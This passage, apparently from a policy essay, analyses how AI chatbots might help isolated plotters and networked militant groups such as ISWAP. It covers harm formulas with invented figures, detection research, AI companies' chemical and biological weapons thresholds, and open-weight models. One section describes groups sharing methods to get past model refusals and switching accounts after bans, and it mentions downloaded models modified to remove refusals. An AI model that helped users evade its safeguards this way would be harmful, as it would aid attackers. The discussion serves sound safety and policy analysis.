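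Territory and ties give a group most of what AI offers, but the group can lose them. Broekaert and Clarke report that Islamic State's vehicle bombs became worse and less deadly towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. An AI adviser might have helped their replacements learn faster. AI can therefore substitute for teachers that a networked group has lost under heavy attack.

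AI might also let a networked group communicate less. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who argues that militants need to communicate to work efficiently but give security services evidence when they do. A cell that asks a chatbot needs to send fewer questions up the chain of command. A lone individual does not send such messages, so would not gain this benefit.

### Expected harm

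Uplift for one attacker is only part of the total danger, which also depends on how many people try and how much damage they do. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula for catastrophic terrorism:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often militants try, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the damage a successful attempt does. If AI doubled the success rate and left the other two unchanged, expected harm would double. If it also doubled the attempt rate, expected harm would quadruple.

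They then judge how likely different pathways are to raise each term. Two of these pathways correspond roughly to the two hypotheses, because skills carried out of war zones mostly reach people with ties to fighters, while AI-assisted planning is open to anyone.

| Pathway | Higher attempt rate | Higher success rate | Greater severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones, near term | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
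| Skills from war zones, as AI advances | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI-assisted planning, near term | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| AI-assisted planning, as AI advances | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |

By these ratings, human experience is more likely than AI to improve an attack, while AI is more likely to bring in new attackers. But each rating gives only the probability that a term will rise, not by how much, and a small improvement that is almost certain could matter less than a large one that is merely possible.

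Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model how pathways interact, which is a serious gap when comparing groups. If experience and AI advice complement each other, experienced fighters with a good AI adviser should gain more than the two pathways would suggest separately. The researchers say that nobody has yet observed experienced personnel combining their skills with AI-assisted design. ISWAP's bomb-makers come close, since they reportedly kept a chatbot open while they worked, but they were making conventional weapons.

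### A worked example

The success rate is the product of the probabilities of several steps. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the group gets sound instruction, practices enough to use it, and avoids discovery by the police beforehand. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and all the figures are invented.

| | Sound instruction | Enough practice | Undetected | Success |
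|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, without AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Isolated, with AI | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| Networked, without AI | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.192 |
| Networked, with AI | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.252 |

AI triples the isolated group's chance of sound instruction and raises its chance of enough practice by half, perhaps because the group wastes fewer attempts. The group's success rate rises from 1.6 to 7.2 per cent, a relative uplift of 4.5. The networked group already has good teachers, so its relative uplift is only 1.3. But its absolute uplift is 6.0 percentage points, slightly more than the isolated group's 5.6. The chances of sound instruction and enough practice multiply, and the networked group starts high on both, so small improvements add more to its success rate than large ones add to the isolated group's. The difference would be larger if the networked group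 were not more likely to be detected.

Whether AI appears to help isolated or networked groups more can therefore depend only on which measure is used. The answer also depends heavily on how AI affects practice. The networked group leads in absolute terms only because AI improves practice as well as instruction. If AI improved instruction alone, the isolated group would gain 0.032 and the networked group 0.024, so the isolated group would lead on both measures.

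The trials so far suggest that AI helps much more with instruction than with practice. In Hong's trial, for example, novices with AI reached intermediate steps more often but were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks. If the same is true of militants, the isolated group's advantage is more robust than the first comparison suggests, although that group is still far less likely to succeed than the networked one. Models that can watch somebody work and correct mistakes would make AI more useful for practice, and networked groups would then gain more in absolute terms.

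### Detection

The example assumes that isolated groups are twice as likely as networked ones to escape detection. Isolation is commonly thought to help groups avoid detection. War on the Rocks reports that lone attackers are better able to avoid disruption, and *Why Terrorist Groups Form International Alliances* notes that allies can expose each other to infiltration and extra government attention.

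START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) gives reason to doubt it. Among the American plots it examined from 1980 to 2015, 50 per cent of those with one participant succeeded at least partly, compared with 61 per cent of those with two or three participants and 73 per cent of those with four or more. The researchers suggest that several people can share the preparation, so that nobody does enough to attract attention, but they call this explanation largely conjecture.

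These success rates reflect more than whether plots were detected. A plot also counted as a failure if the device did not work or the plotters gave up, so larger groups may have been more competent. A quarter of the 504 plots in the full dataset came from environmental extremists, whose sabotage and arson need little skill. A four-person American arson cell also has little in common with an armed group that holds territory. The study is better evidence that extra people help than that outside ties do.

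Even so, changing the assumed chance of going undetected can reverse the ranking. If the networked group's chance were 0.37 instead of 0.40, its absolute uplift would fall just below the isolated group's. If both groups had a chance of 0.5, the networked group would gain 0.075 and the isolated group 0.035.

Detection also depends on the other steps. START found that plots with two or fewer known preparatory acts succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 23.5 per cent for those with more than ten. Part of the difference may arise because police investigate foiled plots thoroughly and so find more of the preparation. But the pattern also fits Kenney's observation that practice exposes militants to discovery. An isolated group that practises more because of AI may be easier to catch, while a veteran unit like South Armagh's may be harder to catch because it makes fewer mistakes.

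To cancel the isolated group's gain, this effect would have to cut the group's chance of going undetected from 0.8 to about 0.18, which would bring its success rate with AI back down to 1.6 per cent. A company that reliably reported dangerous conversations could cause a fall that steep, but not if the user had downloaded the model and ran it privately.

### Who the averages leave out

Multiplying average probabilities also ignores differences between individuals. Of 100 isolated plotters, for example, 20 might find sound instructions without AI, and they are probably the most able and patient. AI helps another 40 find sound instructions, but these people are likely to be worse at practical work too. If only 5 per cent of them get enough practice, compared with 15 per cent of the original 20, about 5 of the 100 have the skill to attack, rather than 9. The success rate with AI is then 4 per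 cent instead of 7.2 per cent, and relative uplift falls from 4.5 to 2.5.

Averages are less misleading for networked groups, because most of their members already have access to sound instruction. Estimates that treat every isolated person as average will tend to exaggerate how well AI substitutes for such instruction, and will miss the few exceptional people, such as Breivik, for whom saving a modest amount of time might be enough.

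### Attempts and severity

Absolute uplift is almost equal in the example, so the difference in expected harm comes mostly from the number and severity of attempts. According to the Global Terrorism Index, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, about nine in ten terrorist attacks happen in countries in conflict, where an attack is five to six times as deadly as in a peaceful country. If, very roughly, networked groups make nine attempts for each one by an isolated group, and each success is five times as deadly, then on the example's figures AI would add about 48 times as much harm through networked groups as through isolated ones. The real ratio could be much smaller because many attackers in war zones have no useful foreign ties, but it would have to be almost 50 times smaller for the added harm to be equal.

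The pattern may differ in wealthy countries. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Attacks by organisations were generally far deadlier than others, but in the United States lone attackers were deadlier. Phillips attributes this to strong American counterterrorism, which makes organised attacks harder. If he is right, AI help for isolated people matters most in the countries whose governments and companies pay most attention to it, while AI's effect on deaths worldwide depends more on how much it helps groups like Boko Haram.

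The calculation also changes for weapons that could kill thousands. So few people try to use them that a few more could greatly raise the attempt rate, and past attacks with guns and bombs are a poor guide to how severe an attack with these deadlier weapons would be.

### Who tries

AI may also change who attempts an attack, and research on chemical and biological weapons gives some hints about who that would be. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key* reports that larger organisations were more likely to pursue such weapons, and inexperienced ones less likely. *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism* (McCann, 2021) found that being an individual was among the strongest predictors of pursuing them. The two findings need not conflict, because the START study covered only organisations. Together they suggest that interest may be greatest among large, experienced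 groups and among people acting alone. Substitution matters most for people acting alone, since many of them presumably have the intent but little else they would need.

If AI also doubled the number of isolated plotters in the example from 100 to 200, the expected number of successes would rise from 1.6 to 14.4. Half of those successes would come from people who would not otherwise have tried. They would probably be less able than the original 100, so 14.4 is an upper estimate on these assumptions.

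More attempts do not always mean more harm. A chatbot that made an ambitious weapon sound feasible could draw someone away from a simpler attack they would probably have completed. An accurate answer might also persuade someone that the project was hopeless. Networked groups already have commanders who judge whether a plan is feasible, as José Padilla's superiors did when they rejected his plan for a nuclear bomb, so AI probably has less effect on what these groups attempt.

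The kind of attack also matters. Lohmann argues in *Jihad on Main Street* that would-be bombers become a serious threat when they first make contact with a jihadist group, while would-be shooters become one when they radicalise. If AI could replace that contact, bombings by people with no known ties should become more common, and the police would have no meetings or messages with known militants to detect. The public cases of plotters who used chatbots do not yet show this.

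## What this means for threat models at AI companies and governments

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which step AI would change. AI companies write threat models into the policies that determine when a new model needs stronger safeguards. A company that plans for a science graduate working alone will run different tests and miss different dangers than one that plans for a unit like ISWAP's.

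### The attackers in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities.

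For CB-2, "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline avoids the problem with the Beam trial, which compared one recent model with another.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds in 2025. OpenAI's April framework set its lower threshold at meaningful help for novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in making known threats, and its higher threshold at help for experts in developing a highly dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's September framework referred to actors with low to medium resources. This is a different test, because a group's resources don't determine its expertise. For example, a rich group can assign its work on bacteria to a virologist, while a poor one can include a good chemist. Both companies revise these frameworks often, so the current wording may differ.

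Anthropic has changed the more capable attacker in its threat model more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes (Anthropic, 2026), and in May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies' safety documents, objects that the revised threshold is strictly harder to cross, because it counts only a model that can replace scarce top specialists, while the earlier one counted significant help to threat actors in general.

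In June 2026, Anthropic applied the new wording and judged, in a summary reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. Under the earlier wording, as Mowshowitz describes it, that finding would have been a strong reason to say the model had crossed the threshold.

Aum's record partly supports his objection. A model could make such a team much more dangerous by helping it find out why its agents failed, without replacing a leading scientist. But even a model that did replace one might not be enough for a group as badly managed as Aum.

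### Two judgements from late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had ruled that model out of CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biology safeguards as its Fable models.

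In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of an exercise in which expert teams used the model for 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

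The model may have saved experts nearly three weeks of desk work on plans that probably would not have worked. The time saved is an estimate, since no comparison group did the task without the model, and Hong's trial showed that people's beliefs about how much AI helps can change a lot with experience.

The exercise was also short. Teams reported problems with the software and tools around the model, which a group using it every day for a year would have time to solve.

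Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. His first complaint is more serious, because outsiders cannot tell whether a steady rise in scores is reassuring unless a company says beforehand what result would change its mind. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of the decision on Mythos 5.1, recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, enlarge its tests with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments.

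### Who is missing

The attackers in Anthropic's policy match some of the groups that research on militant learning describes better than others.

| Group | Nearest attacker in the policy | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual or small cell, such as Amawi's in Ohio | CB-1: basic technical background | Many have less training, and most choose guns, knives or ordinary bombs |
| Rich isolated organisation, such as Aum | Between the two: it had scientists and millions of dollars but wanted known weapons | Its problems included management and diagnosing failure |
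| Networked group, such as ISWAP | None | It has trainers, specialists and years of practice, but uses conventional weapons |
| Trained scientist with laboratory access, such as the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters | None | The skill and the materials are already there |

Aum's case shows a gap between the two thresholds. A model might help experienced scientists make a known weapon without being much use to people with an undergraduate degree, and strictly it would then cross neither threshold. The gap hardly matters for Anthropic's strongest models, which already have CB-1 safeguards, but it could matter for a weaker model such as Claude Sonnet 5, whose effect on experts Anthropic was less sure about.

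The cases Anthropic has found involve trained people. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, and Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that some of the users belonged to state-backed research groups. "Could support" is a weak standard, since much legitimate research on dangerous viruses meets it. Scientists may also be easier to notice than novices because they ask more specific questions. Still, safeguards evidently also have to deal with people who already know a field.

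Neither threshold covers an expert intermediary who questions a model for other people, as ISWAP's AI units did for its fighters. Trials of novices don't test this case because the participants have nobody to filter out bad answers, and trials of experts don't test it because they measure what the experts produce, not what they can pass on to many other people.

The policy does not cover conventional attacks. Anthropic says the policy is for the most severe harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems, and that its usage rules deal with the rest. Those rules forbid help with attacks, and Anthropic tests whether its models follow them, but a bad result does not count towards any threshold. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance, which are closer to what most attackers need.

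In an interview with the Washington Examiner, Juelich calls this neglected area the "operational middle ground". A formal threshold for it would be hard to set. Models already answer everyday questions about engines, maps and first aid, and the same answers help armed groups, so every current model might already exceed a strict threshold. It would be more useful for companies to publish results for explosives and attack planning in the same detail as those for biology, and to explain how they respond when those results get worse.

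### Testing safeguards against organised users

Juelich wants companies and governments to test safeguards against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back", as HSToday quotes her. Her interviewees described moving to another account when a company blocked one, and a tester working alone for an afternoon does not reproduce that behavior.

Sharing can greatly increase the number of people who get past a model's refusals. Suppose each of 50 people independently has a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of finding a way past them in a month. Testing people individually would give a 2 per cent success rate. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, and if that person tells the others, all 50 have the method. The risk then depends on how soon the company notices and blocks the method.

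Anthropic has done part of this. It pays outsiders to look for ways past its safeguards, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that would find at least as many as the hundreds of people in that programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met the goal in October, based on a comparison with the outsiders' results against its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic says it hopes to stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams. This is a serious answer to the problem of numbers. But the comparison concerned biological weapons, whereas ISWAP asked about conventional attacks, and counting weaknesses does not show whether a company can recognise the same group when it returns under new names.

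If a test against organised users leads a company to block more, biologists will bear much of the burden, because stricter safeguards also stop harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut its blocks on biology questions by about 85 per cent in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly puts 542 questions to models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the benign questions to about 57 per cent.

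One way to reduce that burden is to vet users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is identical to Fable 5.2 except for its looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to organisations that apply through its verification programmes. Vetting should keep out most novices and militants, but it would do less against an insider with good credentials, like the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters.

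The proposal is easiest to justify for weapons that can kill thousands, where dangerous questions tend to be distinctive. It is less promising for conventional attacks, where what attackers ask often looks as harmless as ISWAP's questions about motorcycles.

### Pooling what companies and agencies know

Outside researchers largely missed ISWAP's AI training, although different observers could have seen different parts of it. A company might have noticed odd accounts, an intelligence agency might have tracked the trainers, and Juelich heard about the sessions from people who had left the group.

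Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, proposes a centre to combine such information. She told the Washington Examiner that government officials with security clearances would work there with AI company representatives, under rules protecting both secret intelligence and company data. They would assess how particular groups use AI or might try to, and test models on classified scenarios. Keeping this work inside the centre would also reduce the risk of published assessments giving militants ideas.

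Knowing what particular militant groups can do and where they fail would help companies build threat models, because companies now have to guess at their attackers. If a company knew that a group had engineers and a workshop but kept failing at one step, it could test whether its model helped with that step. Hersman complains that companies now build their guardrails "generically".

The main objections concern who would take part and what they would share. Boko Haram's members also used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, whose developer would be very unlikely to join an American centre for people with security clearances. Companies might also hesitate to report cases that embarrass them, and their users have good reason to object to intelligence agencies reading their private conversations. An agency could ask for far more of those conversations than counterterrorism needs. The centre would therefore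 need narrow rules on what companies share, which would make it less useful against people whose conversations are not clearly alarming.

Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked the September cases voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. OpenAI was also free to decide not to contact the police about a user who later allegedly carried out an attack. A law specifying when a company must report would settle some of these cases without a new institution, though it might lead companies to report everything to protect themselves.

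### Longer trials with teams

Trials of teams would cover the group learning that tests of individuals miss, but they yield fewer data points from the same number of participants. If Hong's 153 participants had worked in teams of four, the trial would have had 38 teams, or 19 in each condition. Even if 6 of the 19 teams with AI had finished, compared with 2 of the 19 without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

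It would help to measure an outcome that can be recorded for every team, such as how many days it needs to recover from losing a member. Such measures are less informative about final success, but they would give a usable answer from a few dozen teams.

The other difficulty is that new models come out faster than a long trial can finish. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a six-month trial of Mythos 5 would have ended after two newer versions had replaced it. Companies can't hold back each release for that long. But a trial of an older model can still be useful, because how teams divide the work, who questions the model and whether notes are kept when someone leaves probably change more slowly than the models. Governments or universities could run one long trial every year or two, and companies could use the results to interpret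 their own short tests.

Volunteers will still differ from militants, but that is equally true in the trials companies already rely on.

### Watching for learning

A model's knowledge is only a rough guide to what militants can do with it, so governments could also watch for signs that groups are learning. Juelich's findings suggest several, including foreign trainers who teach AI, specialist units, and commanders who routinely review failed attacks.

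Companies could also look for signs of practice in conversations. A user who asks a single question about a weapon may only be curious, but one who returns to report a failed attempt is probably practising. The history of militant groups suggests that practice is the harder and more important part of learning.

However, most people who report failures to a chatbot are students, hobbyists and professionals, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. If 10 in every million users are plotters, a detector that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand would flag about 1,000 harmless people along with the 9 plotters. Reviewers could narrow the list by requiring several signs together, but they would miss careful plotters.

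For governments, the most telling signs, such as a workshop solving a problem, are often harder to see than propaganda, which is public. A government whose threat model relied on such signs alone would often react too late, so they are better used to check companies' estimates than to replace them.

### The case for planning around the novice

Companies had good reasons to begin with the novice. Far more people have a basic technical education than belong to trained teams, and the harm from a mass-casualty weapon could outweigh a very low chance of success.

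Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 novices would try to use a weapon that kills a million people if it works, and that AI raises each one's chance of success by one in 100,000. AI's help would then add 100,000 expected deaths. If AI also led to 500 more successful conventional attacks, each killing ten people, that would add 5,000. On these numbers, the novices deserve most of the attention. But if AI raised each novice's chance by only one in ten million, it would add 1,000 expected deaths, and the conventional attacks would matter more. No trial can tell those two increases apart, so the choice of which threat to prioritize depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure.

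A better argument for focusing on novices is that safeguards can only remove the help that AI adds. If a chatbot refuses to help, a commander can often ask an experienced comrade, but a novice may have no one else to ask. Novices are also much easier to recruit for trials than experts, let alone militants.

This justifies keeping CB-1 as the test for when a model needs strong safeguards, but not using novices to test whether those safeguards hold. A trained team is harder to stop, and a safeguard that stops the team will usually stop a novice too. The argument also depends on a refusal leaving the novice without help, which is less true now that some capable models are free to download.

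### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic recommends that developers show that neither their products nor the theft of a model's weights would make users much more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which are the numbers that make a model work. People who download them need no account and can use a version that others have modified to remove its refusals.

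Modified open-weight models change access most for isolated people. Someone using one doesn't need the help with accounts and refusals that ISWAP got from its trainers, which removes one advantage of belonging to a network. No company sees the conversation either, so none can report it to the police. Networked groups also benefit because they no longer depend on contacts abroad to keep their accounts working, but they already had access.

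Several things limit the effect of open-weight models. The largest ones need expensive computers, and the small ones that run on a laptop give worse answers. A person who pays a company to host a large model leaves a record with that company. Downloading a model also doesn't improve a person's practical skills. The timing is uncertain too. Kempkey and colleagues make all their forecasts conditional on militants getting access to capable models, and they decline to predict when that will happen.

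Open-weight models also make every other company's safeguards less effective. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 with the related argument that the risk depends on what all developers do, and that slowing down alone could leave less careful ones in the lead. The argument is reasonable, but any company can use it to excuse doing less.

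If an open-weight model reaches CB-1, strong safeguards on closed models will mainly stop people who don't know about the open model or can't run it. That may still be a large group, because many would-be attackers are impatient and use whatever chatbot they already have. Governments could use the months after a closed model reaches the threshold, and before an open one does, to tighten controls on the materials an attacker would have to buy. Developers of open models can also leave the most dangerous information out of the training data, though nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. To catch an isolated person using such a model, the police would have to rely on what happens away from the computer, such as purchases, practice and accidents.
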